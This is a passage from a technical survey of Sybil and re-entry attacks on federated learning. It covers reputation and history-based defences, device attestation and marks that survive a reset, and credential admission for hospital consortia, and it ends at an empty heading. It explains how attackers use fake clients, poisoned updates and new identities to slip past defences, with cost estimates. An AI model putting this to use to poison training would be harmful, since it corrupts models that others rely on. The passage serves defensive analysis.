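If two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them, pardoning cuts the honest client's similarity to $0.3 \times 0.3/0.95$, or about 0.095. Its weight is then 0.905, against 0.05 for each Sybil. Dividing by the largest weight gives 1 and 0.055, and the last step turns these into 1 and 0. Without the last step, 990 Sybils with a weight of 0.055 would together count for about as much as 55 honest clients. Fung and colleagues found that an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest clients succeeded when they left out this step.

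FoolsGold's main experiments did not use its update history, so most of its published results describe a per-round defence. In a separate test with five Sybils whose updates varied a lot from round to round, the attack failed only when FoolsGold used the history. When a client returns under a new identity, FoolsGold can judge only its current update, which may still be enough to expose a group of Sybils that attack together.

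FoolsGold does not help against an adversary that uses one identity at a time, because there is no second Sybil to resemble the first. In the tests by Fung and colleagues, it did worst against a single attacker. On one dataset, of network traffic, it also penalised an honest client that appeared to be colluding with the attacker. If the server discards the history of a client that leaves, FoolsGold faces a single attacker again each time the adversary returns under a new identity.

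Fung and colleagues suggest running FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum, set to allow for one bad client. The combination stopped a simultaneous attack by five Sybils and a lone client trying to replace the model, which neither defence could do alone. Re-entry does not weaken this remedy because Multi-Krum is applied to each round separately, but a lone quiet attacker could still get through.

### Reputation scores

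*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) uses the same kind of similarity to give each client a lasting reputation. The server compares each client's summed update history with those of other clients and averages the few highest similarities. If the average exceeds a threshold, the client's reputation falls by 0.1, or by 0.05 in the tests on loan data. Otherwise it rises by the same amount. Similarity also reduces the weight of the client's current update, while a low reputation makes the server less likely to select the client again.

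In a test with 100 clients and handwritten digits, Awan and colleagues had malicious clients relabel one digit as another. With 20 malicious clients, the attack succeeded on 1.9% of the targeted images, and the model's accuracy was 85.22%. With only one, the attack succeeded on 8.43% and accuracy fell to 81.23%. The lone client did more damage because there were no other malicious clients for it to resemble. Adding Multi-Krum cut its success rate to 2.7% and raised accuracy to 84.88%.

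The design does not deal with re-registration. Awan and colleagues assume a fixed share of malicious clients, and their algorithm sets every reputation at the start, with no rule for clients that join later. If the server treats a newcomer like any other client, a new identity erases all earlier penalties, because every client starts with the top score. The penalties still have some effect on an adversary that stays, but one that can easily return has no reason to stay once its score begins to fall.

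The more recent *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) uses a simpler record, the training loss (a measure of the model's error) that each client sends with its update. The server watches how this loss changes over time, which takes little computation and does not require inspecting the updates themselves. But a new identity has no earlier losses to compare, and because clients report their own losses, an adversary could make up a plausible series. The paper also places the method in the cross-device setting, where a phone generally takes part at most once in a training task, so even an honest phone would generally report too few losses to show a trend.

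### Rounds needed to block a client

The delay before a ban matters because an adversary can leave before the ban takes effect. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) combines a per-round filter with a record of how often each client fails it. The filter compares each client's model with the weighted average of all the models and discards those whose similarity to it is unusually low or high. It repeats this with the remaining models until it finds no more outliers.

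The record is a count of good and bad updates. After $g$ good and $b$ bad ones, the server represents its belief about the client's reliability by a Beta distribution, a curve over all values from 0 to 1, with parameters $3+g$ and $3+b$. It blocks the client permanently when

$$P(\text{reliability} \le 0.5) > 0.95$$

Muñoz-González and colleagues say that blocking a client takes at least five rounds. But their formula gives a probability of 0.945 after five bad updates in a row, just under the threshold, and 0.967 after six. The difference may come from how they number the rounds. In most of their experiments, clients that sent random noise were blocked in five rounds on average, while the average for label-flipping clients was as high as 13.7.

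A good record delays a block. If a client first sends 20 good updates, the server blocks it only after its 33rd bad one. By that measure, the scheme is stricter with newcomers than with established clients, so re-entry does not always help the adversary.

Re-entry also does less damage here than to a scheme that relies entirely on bans, because the filter still discards conspicuous updates from the new identity. Blocking therefore mainly saves communication. In a run of 100 rounds with 30% bad clients, blocking them after five rounds saves 28.5% of the traffic. The adversary gains most from updates that the filter misses, and Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks, including backdoors, might get through.

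*FLDetector* (2022) takes longer to decide. The server predicts each client's next update from its last one and the change in the model:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{i,t} = \Delta_{i,t-1} + \hat{H}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{H}_t$ is the server's estimate, based on recent rounds, of how updates respond to changes in the model. An honest client's updates should change roughly as predicted. The server averages each client's prediction errors over ten rounds and tests whether the clients fall into distinct groups. If they do, it splits them into two groups and removes the one with the larger errors. In the experiments, detection began at round 50 and caught attackers at about round 60.

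A new identity has no previous update to predict from and needs ten further rounds to fill the window. An adversary that changes identity every few rounds would leave the server with little to average. The published method also restarts training after it removes the attackers. This undoes the damage they did, but a returning adversary could cause training inflation by deliberately getting caught. If it came back after each restart and the server took 60 rounds to catch it each time, training would never get past round 60.

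FLDetector may also miss attackers that do not leave and rejoin under new identities. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed this to differences between honest clients' data.

### Proofs that depend on fixed membership

The clearest mathematical account of what a new identity is worth comes from work on running totals. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider $m$ workers that draw examples from the same source. In each round, every worker sends a gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest, which plays the part of an update. The server keeps the total

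$$B_i = \sum_{t=1}^{k} g_{t,i}$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is worker $i$'s gradient in round $t$. It removes the worker permanently if its total lies too far from a median of all the totals. The allowance is

$$4V\sqrt{TC}, \qquad C = \log\frac{16mT}{\delta}$$

$T$ is the length of the run, $V$ is the largest distance between an honest gradient and the true one, and $\delta$ is the failure probability the operator accepts. The server keeps a similar total of how far each worker's gradients point along the path the model has taken. A separate check removes any worker whose gradient in any round lies more than $4V$ from that round's median.

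An honest worker's errors partly cancel, so its accumulated error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. If a worker pushes steadily in one direction, its error grows in proportion to the number of rounds and eventually exceeds the threshold for removal. The proof shows that with high probability the server never removes an honest worker, and that bad workers who remain can do only limited harm.

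The allowance depends on the full length of the run, even for a worker that has taken part in only a few rounds. (One step of the proof writes it in terms of the worker's last accepted round, but the algorithm and the theorem both use $T$.) If one adversary uses $s$ identities in turn, each can stray by the full amount, so the total is

$$s \times 4V\sqrt{TC}$$

The paper assumes a fixed set of workers, and this calculation extends its setting to workers who join later. The published algorithm compares totals from the first round onwards, so it would probably remove an honest latecomer for having missed the earlier rounds. A server that admits newcomers would have to compare their totals with other workers' totals over the same rounds, as the calculation assumes.

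The single-round check lets an identity stray by at most $4V$ a round, so the identity needs about $\sqrt{TC}$ rounds to use up its allowance. With 10,000 rounds, ten workers and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 435 rounds, so 23 identities, used one after another, can cover the whole run. Together they can stray as far as if the server kept no totals.

An operator could make this harder. Alistarh and colleagues prove that an honest worker's total stays within $4V\sqrt{tC}$ of the median after $t$ rounds, so the allowance could grow with the time an identity has been present. With $s$ identities active for $T/s$ rounds each, the total would then be

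$$s \times 4V\sqrt{\frac{TC}{s}} = \sqrt{s} \times 4V\sqrt{TC}$$

The table gives the total for the same run as a multiple of what one identity could do.

| Identities used in turn | Allowance fixed by length of run | Allowance growing with time present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 23 | 23 | 4.8 |
| 529 | 23 | 23 |

With the growing allowance, the adversary needs 529 identities to cancel the benefit of the totals, and each identity lasts only about 19 rounds. The change requires only a record of when each client joined. It would make little difference where identities are free, but could make an attack much more expensive where they have a price.

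The totals also determine how accurate the final model can be. In the original result, bad workers add an error proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\alpha$ is their share of the workers. If each bad worker is a succession of $s$ identities under the fixed allowance, that term in the bound grows by a factor of $s$. Once $s$ reaches about $\sqrt{T/C}$, that term no longer shrinks with $T$, so a longer run does not lower the bound on the error from poisoning.

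### SafeguardSGD and shorter memories

SafeguardSGD extends this approach to the harder optimisation problems of training neural networks. The server keeps two totals for each worker, one over a short window and one over a longer one, and each allowance grows with the square root of the window's length. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the windows were one and six passes through the training data. The totals reset to zero at the end of each window, but in the basic version removal is permanent.

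Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to stay just inside these limits. The malicious workers sent their true gradient multiplied by −0.6. The server caught none of them, but the model's accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 89.3%. With a multiplier of −0.7, the server caught between none and all four of them, depending on chance, and accuracy did not fall. That result may not hold if removed workers can return, because each would start again with an empty total.

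Another version of SafeguardSGD readmits every worker at the end of each long window, so identities need to stay fixed only within a window, and the proof still applies. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that it can cope with good and bad workers swapping identities every six passes through the data. In their experiment with readmission, the model still performed well under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. The proof does not cover an adversary that replaces a removed identity mid-window.

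These proofs also assume that honest gradients differ only by chance. In federated learning, a hospital with unusual patients may pull the model in the same direction every round, so its total can stray as steadily as an attacker's. A server with an allowance tight enough to catch the attacker may also exclude the hospital.

### Honest clients who stay out

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often classify honest clients as malicious, especially when some attackers try to ruin the model and others try to plant a specific error.

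When bans do not hold, such mistakes gradually shift the balance in the adversary's favour. An honest hospital that the server excludes will probably stay out or appeal, while an adversary comes back under another name. As an illustration, take 90 honest clients and 10 adversarial ones. Suppose the server wrongly excludes 0.5% of the remaining honest clients in each round, and every excluded adversary returns immediately. After $t$ rounds, the number of honest clients left is

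$$90 \times 0.995^t$$

| Round | Honest clients | Adversarial clients | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 55 | 10 | 15% |
| 162 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 300 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 438 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Per-round rules are unaffected when a client changes its name, but they become less reliable when a faulty ban list removes the honest majority they depend on. The adversary makes up half of the clients after about 438 rounds, even though its own numbers never increase. Robust aggregation can fail much earlier. After about round 162, a trimmed mean that discards 20% of the values at each end can no longer remove all the bad ones.

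A constant error rate is a simplification. Detectors are likely to exclude clients with unusual data first, so the rate may fall once those clients are gone. But they may hold the only examples of a rare disease or a minority dialect, so losing them can harm the model more than losing the same number of typical clients.

Letting bans expire would limit the loss. If the server in the example readmitted everyone every 50 rounds, the number of honest clients would never fall below about 70, and the adversarial share would never exceed 12.5%. Readmission gives little to an adversary that can already return at will, but it would give much more to one that identity controls are keeping out. The right length for a ban therefore depends partly on how hard it is to get a new identity.

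## Identity checks on phones and other consumer devices

How hard it is to get a new identity on a phone depends on what the server uses to identify a client. A service with millions of users has four main options.

The network address is the weakest identity check. A phone usually gets a new address when it switches from wi-fi to a mobile network, and many honest phones can share one address behind the same router. Banning an address therefore barely slows an adversary and may shut out honest phones that share it. An address also reveals roughly where a user is.

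An app can instead create a random identifier when it first runs. The identifier reveals almost nothing about the user, but anyone can get a new one by reinstalling the app.

Opening an account may require an email address, a phone number or nothing, depending on the service. Of the identity checks, an account also reveals the most, because it can tie a person's training activity to a name. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) gives Facebook and Twitter as examples of services with so many fake accounts that an adversary could easily add fake clients to the training of a model on their users' data.

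The strongest candidate for an identity check is a key that the phone creates in protected hardware, together with an attestation, a signed statement that the device and its software are genuine. An emulator, which imitates a phone on an ordinary computer, should not be able to get this attestation. An adversary who wants a thousand such identities at once therefore needs close to a thousand real devices, which *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates at about \$25 each. A well-designed attestation need not reveal who owns the phone.

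### Google's 2019 design

Bonawitz and colleagues at Google wanted devices to participate anonymously, which ruled out checking user accounts, so they relied on Android's remote attestation. They say this gives "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They leave aside attackers who steer the model with a farm of genuine, unmodified phones.

The design also leaves an operator with very little evidence for deciding which phone to ban. The server keeps updates in memory only until it has combined them, and it keeps no log of what each phone sent, so that an intruder in the data centre cannot steal one. When secure aggregation is on, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. An operator who later discovers that one round damaged the model cannot find out which phone was responsible.

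Google's newer system moves the computation from phones to servers. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe phones that upload encrypted data, which only approved programs can process. These programs run inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's hardware whose software outsiders can verify. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) had proposed a similar architecture and listed susceptibility to Sybil attacks among the weaknesses of the alternative, cryptographic aggregation. Daly and colleagues present their system as an advance in privacy and device coverage. It should also make update poisoning harder, because a client can falsify the data it uploads but cannot directly set the values of an update.

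### What attestation proves

Android apps usually check devices through Google's Play Integrity service, which returns a verdict to the app's server. Since May 2025, verdicts on Android 13 and later have required evidence from the phone's hardware, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. There are three levels:

- **Basic** means that the check ran on a physical Android device. Its operating system may be modified, and the device may be relaying requests for a virtual phone.
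- **Device** means that the phone is a certified model with a locked bootloader, running its manufacturer's software.
- **Strong** also requires a security update within the past year.

Google estimated that the update requirement would reduce the number of "strong" verdicts by about 14.5%. An operator who requires a "strong" verdict excludes honest people with older phones, whose data may differ from everyone else's. Play Integrity leaves the decision to block a device to the developer. *Project Florida* (2023), a platform for federated learning, can require a satisfactory verdict from Play Integrity or Huawei's equivalent before a device joins a training task.

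An operator can also verify a phone's certificates directly by checking that they lead back to Google's root certificate and that Google has not revoked any of them. The operator has to keep these checks up to date. Manufacturers' attestation keys sometimes leak, and A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how Android is replacing long-lived factory keys with short-lived certificates. Google also introduced a new root certificate. According to Bayton, an Android documentation site, any verification system that had not added it by April 10, 2026 would reject most modern Android devices. A server that lacked the new certificate and imposed lasting bans for failed attestation could have excluded most of its honest clients that day.

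Apple's equivalent is App Attest. As Apple's *Mitigate fraud with App Attest and DeviceCheck* explains, it works in five steps:

1. The app creates a key pair in the phone's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware that holds the private key.
2. The developer's server sends a one-time challenge.
3. Apple verifies the device and signs an attestation for the key, which includes a hash of the app's identity.
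4. The server checks the signature, the challenge and the app's identity, and stores the public key.
5. The app signs later messages with the private key. A counter that only goes up lets the server detect copies of old messages.

The attestation contains no hardware identifier, and the key does not survive reinstallation. Apple designed it this way to prevent tracking, but as a result, banning a key blocks only one installation. If the user reinstalls the app, the phone creates a new key and passes again because it is still a genuine phone running the genuine app. Attestation makes it expensive to hold many identities at once, but does much less to stop one phone from using many in succession.

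Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes a signal that can reveal repeated reinstallation, an approximate count of the keys a device has attested for an app over the past 30 days. If a user reinstalled the app after each of six bans in a month, the phone's count would be about seven. The count also rises when an honest user restores a backup or passes the phone on, so developers have to learn what is normal for their app. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) advises them to assess risk before blocking anyone. Android has a similar signal, which flags devices that request unusually many verdicts (Android Developers Blog, 2025). These signals work best against one device serving many clients, but an adversary who reinstalls once a month would look much like an ordinary user.

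Some attestation schemes reveal which device is attesting. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) assumes that an attestation token may reveal the device or its user, and divides the work between two parties. One checks the device and limits how often it contributes, and the other issues an anonymous token for the task.

### Marks that survive a reset

Apple and Google also let developers attach a small mark to a physical device, which is the closest available option to banning a phone. Apple or Google recognises the device and stores the mark on its own servers. The developer decides what the mark means and can read it later, but never receives an identifier for the device. The table is based on Apple's *Accessing and modifying per-device data* and Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)*.

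| | Apple DeviceCheck | Google device recall |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the mark | 2 bits (four possible labels) | 3 bits (eight possible labels) |
| Survives | Reinstallation, full erase, change of owner | Reinstallation, device reset |
| Date stored with it | Month of last change | Month in which each bit was set |
| Shared between | All of a developer's apps | All of a developer's apps |
| Lasts until | The developer resets it | The developer resets it, or 3 years after last use |
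| Status | Available since iOS 11 | Beta |

To enforce a ban, a federated server would read the mark whenever a phone checked in and refuse the phone if the ban bit was set. The server would set the bit after a phone sent a bad update, but to do this it must know which phone sent the update. Google's 2019 design does not allow that when secure aggregation is on.

Google lets a server write the mark for up to 14 days after an integrity check. With ten-minute rounds, that is 2,016 rounds, which is ample time for a defence that judges each update as it arrives. If the evidence emerges after that, the server has to wait for the phone to check in again, and it may not be able to recognise the phone if the user has reinstalled the app.

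Two or three bits can record a ban or a short count of offences, but not the long histories that FoolsGold and SafeguardSGD use. Google also forbids developers from using device recall for tracking or fingerprinting, so they could not legitimately use it as a general client identifier.

Because the mark stays with the phone, the next owner inherits the ban. Apple leaves developers to decide when to clear the mark, for example after a sale, but a developer may never learn of the sale. Google suggests ignoring or resetting old marks. The ban can also affect an owner whose phone was infected with malware, since erasing the phone may remove the malware but leaves the ban in place. Resale also makes re-entry cheaper. An adversary who buys a phone for \$25 and sells it for \$15 after the ban has paid \$10 for the identity.

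No device check stops someone from buying or renting genuine phones in bulk. Attestation also covers only the software, so a certified phone running an unmodified app will train correctly on any false data its user enters. But if the phone's protections hold, attestation limits the attacker to data poisoning.

### Random selection and bulk identities

Random selection leaves a single returning phone with little influence. If a server picks 1,000 of 1,000,000 phones for each round, it selects any particular phone about once in 1,000 rounds, so an adversary needs about 1,000 phones to average one poisoned update per round. Even then, the server picks none of them in about 37% of rounds. The adversary would need about 4,600 phones to have at least one selected in 99% of rounds.

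Suppose the adversary has 1,000 phones among the million, and the server detects every bad update and immediately bans the phone that sent it. If the bans hold, the expected number of poisoned updates over $T$ rounds is

$$1000\,(1 - 0.999^T)$$

If banned phones can return at once, the expected number is simply $T$.

| Rounds in the run | Poisoned updates if phones return at once | Poisoned updates if bans hold |
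|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 394 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Even perfect detection and permanent bans prevent only about a fifth of the poisoned updates over 500 rounds, but nine tenths over 10,000 rounds. In short runs, the price of the first thousand identities matters much more than whether any of them can return after a ban.

These figures assume that every phone is equally likely to be selected. In the system Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the server picks a few hundred phones from the tens of thousands that have checked in during a given period, then suggests when each should check in again. A phone that was always available could take part far more often than average. If the server picked 300 of 30,000 connected phones, such a phone would have a 1 in 100 chance each time, ten times the chance in the example above. Limiting how often each device may contribute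 would remove most of this advantage. Daly and colleagues' newer system should also reduce it, because the server schedules the use of data it has already collected.

### The dispute over realistic numbers

Researchers disagree about how many malicious clients a real system is likely to face. Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts and Google, argue that papers on poisoning assume unrealistically many. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into the device.

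They base this partly on the money and effort an attack takes. An attacker who buys or hijacks phones must also avoid anti-malware services and keep up with frequent changes to the app. Anyone who could do this on a large scale might prefer to steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. With plain averaging and no robust rule, the model's accuracy was as follows.

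| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust", but the last column hardly supports this. Elsewhere, they say that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a production system. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of clients malicious, robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings, and norm-bounding, which shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed length, protected the model as well as more elaborate methods.

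Keeping modified software out also seems valuable. In the table, update poisoning did more damage than data poisoning on all three datasets, even with a tenth as many malicious clients.

Throughout their argument, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already have adequate protection against Sybil attacks. They say that if an adversary could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning.

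Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reject that assumption. Their attacker does not break into anyone's phone but runs fake clients in emulators, many to a machine. The fake clients have no training data. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and in each round every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a large number. If a parameter is now 3 and its value in the useless model is 0.5, then with $\lambda = 10$ each fake client sends −25. All the fake clients push towards the same point in every round, so their effects add up. The attack also suits re-entry, because a replacement needs only $w'$ and the current model to continue where a banned client stopped. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) developed this idea of pushing consistently across rounds.

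In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, adding 10 fake ones reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. With the trimmed mean, adding 100 fake clients cut accuracy on the Purchase data by 32%, even though the server knew how many to allow for. Norm-bounding helped only partly. On pictures of clothing, the best accuracy under attack with both defences was 0.68, compared with 0.85 without an attack.

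Cao and Gong found that selecting as few as 1% of clients per round made little difference, and they present this as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues. The result is expected because random selection doesn't change the average share of fake clients in each round. But the attacker still has to create enough fake clients to reach that share. If there are a million genuine clients, adding 10% as many fake ones means creating 100,000, which is cheap with emulators but very expensive if each needs a certified phone.

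The two papers are therefore largely about different systems. Mozaffari and colleagues, who include one of the earlier critics, acknowledge this. They expect fake clients in systems built on insecure platforms, and a small number of compromised devices in services like Gboard and Siri. They also tested an attack that combines the two, in which the attacker takes the data from a few compromised devices, uses an image model to generate similar data, and gives it to fake clients.

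Their cost estimates assume that hijacked devices such as cameras and routers sell for \$1 each, and that one in a hundred runs the target app. In a CIFAR10 test with coordinate-wise median aggregation and 20% malicious clients, 251 fake clients reduced accuracy to 32.78% for \$251, while 200 compromised clients reduced it to 10.61% for \$20,000. Five compromised clients and 244 fake ones reduced it to 11.49% for \$500, because genuine data from the five made the fake clients more harmful.

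In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) side with the sceptics, finding that many attacks become weaker or less stable under realistic conditions. But they treat 1% to 10% malicious clients as realistic, which is at least ten times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. They also find that 11 of 14 federated learning platforms and simulators listed no defence against poisoning.

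If a server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, the chance of it picking one particular client five times in a row is 0.001%. Chen and colleagues give this as the chance of an attack lasting five rounds, but an adversary with ten of the 100 identities would have about a 13% chance of getting at least one of them picked in each of the five rounds.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) doubt that fake clients can get past verification, or that anyone could coordinate the 200,000 devices needed to make up 20% of a million clients. They propose malware that poisons updates independently on each infected phone. The attacker would then pay for a way to infect phones, but not for the phones themselves.

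Percentages don't show how much these costs depend on the size of the service. The table applies the \$25 estimate to services of different sizes and includes only the cost of buying phones.

| Eligible phones | 0.01% share | 0.1% share | 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | \$2,500 | \$25,000 | \$250,000 |
| 100 million | \$250,000 | \$2.5 million | \$25 million |
| 1 billion | \$2.5 million | \$25 million | \$250 million |

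Controlling 1% of Gboard's users would cost a quarter of a billion dollars, which supports the sceptics. But in an app with a million users, controlling 0.1%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the practical limit for data poisoning, would cost \$25,000. If the app does not check that devices are genuine, an attacker could use emulators to reach the same share for very little money.

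## Credentials for hospitals and other known institutions

A consortium of hospitals or banks can find out who an applicant is before admitting it, because applicants have licences, owners and street addresses. An issuer checks who each client is and gives it a credential, a signed statement that the client shows to be admitted. An adversary who wants a second identity therefore needs a second institution, or has to convince the issuer that it has one. How long a ban lasts depends mostly on what the issuer checks when a removed member applies again.

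### Joining a consortium

Part of the work is legal. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* advises sites to agree at the outset how the network can add members and which rights and obligations survive when one withdraws. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* describes a European pilot in which the parties signed agreements similar to those of a multi-centre clinical trial. Such an agreement could also extend a ban to a member's subsidiaries and successors. Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* that a pilot can run with a fixed group of organisations, but a permanent service has to handle changes in membership, which makes admission a recurring task.

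The technical part ties a key to an approved name. In NVIDIA's framework FLARE, the project's administrator traditionally generated every site's private key and sent it out. Version 2.8.0 added an alternative in which each site makes its own key and never shares it, according to NVIDIA's *What’s New in FLARE v2.8.0*. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* gives the steps:

1. The administrator creates a root key, which will sign every certificate in the project.
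2. The applicant writes a short file with its name and organisation. The software generates a private key and a certificate request.
3. The applicant sends the request to the administrator, who approves it and returns a signed certificate.
4. The administrator sends a fingerprint of the root certificate through a separate trusted channel, and the applicant compares it with the one it received.
5. The site logs in to the server with these credentials.

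After a client logs in, the server issues it a token and checks the client's name, token and signature on every later message, according to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*.

In step 2, the applicant types its own name. The approval command checks that the request is valid and belongs to the right project, but only the administrator can find out whether "hospital-a" is a hospital. According to the framework's documentation, identity security "depends on the trust of the involved people".

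OpenFL, another open-source framework, adds a phone call to check certificate requests. In the manual procedure described in its *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*, the administrator calls the applicant, who reads out a hash of the request. The call prevents an outsider from substituting a different request in transit. It does not stop an adversary who applies under a new name, because that adversary can answer the phone and read out the correct hash.

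Flower has a weaker default. Unless the operator turns on registration, the server verifies each node's signature but lets any node connect, so an excluded client can return with a new key pair without approval.

### When a removed member applies again

The three frameworks remove different things, but in each one a person decides whether a removed site can return under a new identity.

| Framework | How the operator removes a site | The old certificate or key | What a new identity needs |
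|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA FLARE | Disables the client's name | Stays valid, for three years by default | Approval of a new name |
| Flower, with registration on | Unregisters the public key | Permanently unusable | Registration of a new key |
| OpenFL | Leaves the site off the list of authorised collaborators | Valid for one year | A new certificate and a place on the list |

The FLARE command for banning a client is `disable-client`. The server then rejects the client's attempts to register until an operator enables it again, according to NVIDIA's *System Command*. The block survives a restart, and if the server finds the list of disabled clients but cannot load it, the server does not start. An operator could easily confuse this command with the older `remove_client`, which only releases a client so that it can rejoin after a restart, according to NVIDIA's *Operating NVFLARE*.

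Disabling a client does not revoke its certificate. The only operations in NVIDIA's *Cert Command* are creating a root, requesting a certificate and approving one, so it has none for revocation. The list of disabled clients is a file on one server. If an operator set up a replacement server with the same root and forgot to copy that file, the banned site would be let back in.

A new certificate should not help the banned site if it keeps its old name, because the server blocks that name. But if the site applies under a different name, the server has nothing to match, and the documented approval checks do not include a comparison with the disabled list. Flower's server can still list the nodes it has unregistered, but nothing in a new key links it to an old one.

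A lasting ban therefore depends on the issuer's file on the organisation. The file should contain details that are harder to change than a client name, such as the licence number, the owners and the people who signed the agreement. The issuer has to compare every new application with the files of members it has removed.

### A registry of hospital credentials

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) proposes a system called TBFL that makes this kind of admission auditable. The issuer, which might be a licensing board, a health ministry or the consortium's own governing body, examines a hospital's licence and accreditation. It then signs a credential containing the hospital's blockchain address (derived from its key pair), an expiry date and the time of issue.

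Anyone can pass the credential to a registry, a program that every node of the blockchain runs. The registry authorises the address if the issuer's signature is genuine, the credential has not expired, and it was issued later than the last credential accepted for that address and after the address was last revoked.

The time of issue prevents replay. Credentials on a blockchain are public, so without it a revoked hospital could submit its old credential again. Suppose the issuer signs a credential on 1 March, valid for a year, and revokes it on 1 June. On 2 June the credential still has a genuine signature and nine months to run, but the registry rejects it because it was issued before the revocation. The registry would accept a new credential issued on 10 June.

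In each round, an authorised hospital trains the model and sends the registry a commitment (a hash of its update). Before recording the commitment, the registry checks again that the hospital's credential has not expired or been revoked. The hospital sends the update directly to the server, which discards any update that does not match a recorded hash from the same sender. A revocation blocks the hospital's next commitment, even in the middle of a round, but a commitment already recorded still counts in that round.

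Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from an identity without a valid credential reaches the model, on four assumptions:

- The issuer is honest, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- The signatures and hashes are secure.
- The blockchain keeps its records intact and eventually includes every valid transaction.
- The server follows the protocol and aggregates exactly the updates that the registry admitted in that round.

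The proof is a short argument about access control that depends mostly on the assumption that the issuer is honest. Creating a Sybil identity now requires, in the paper's words, "deceiving or corrupting the issuer", rather than just generating a key pair.

### Ten hospitals and up to fifteen Sybils

To test the system, Tertulino and colleagues trained a small network to predict which patients would die in hospital. They used 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. The patient died in 2.16% of these admissions. They divided the admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. In one division, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions and death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%.

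Starting in round 10 of 50, between two and fifteen Sybils joined the ten hospitals. In the most realistic attack, each Sybil trained on 5,000 real records with deaths labeled as survivals and vice versa. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows means over three runs.

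| Defence | 5 label-flipping Sybils (33%) | 10 label-flipping Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The robust rules withstood five Sybils but failed with ten. With ten, Krum's AUC was 0.113, so the model gave the survivor the higher risk in almost nine out of ten pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor. It had largely learned the inverted labels. The rules failed even though the server set them to expect the actual number of Sybils (capped for Krum at the most the rule allows), which a real operator would not know.

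The gate rejected all 15,785 commitments that Sybils sent during training, and all 385 of their attempts to authorise themselves. Even with fifteen Sybils, accuracy matched that of a run with no attack. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this result was built into the design. The Sybils had no credentials, so the server averaged updates from the same ten hospitals as it would have without them. The runs confirm that the software enforces its rules, but like the login experiment by Szeląg and colleagues, they do not test whether an issuer would have refused the Sybils credentials.

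The training runs also used a simpler registry, in which the issuer enters approved addresses itself. In a separate benchmark of the signed credentials, the registry rejected a forged credential, an expired one, one belonging to another hospital and one replayed after a revocation.

At 33% Sybils, the gate scored slightly lower than the robust rules because it was used with plain averaging, under which the model got worse in later rounds in some runs even without an attack. When the researchers kept the gate but replaced averaging with the coordinate-wise median, AUC rose to 0.893 and stayed there with five, ten or fifteen Sybils that all sent the same random update.

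### Why FoolsGold yields to varied updates

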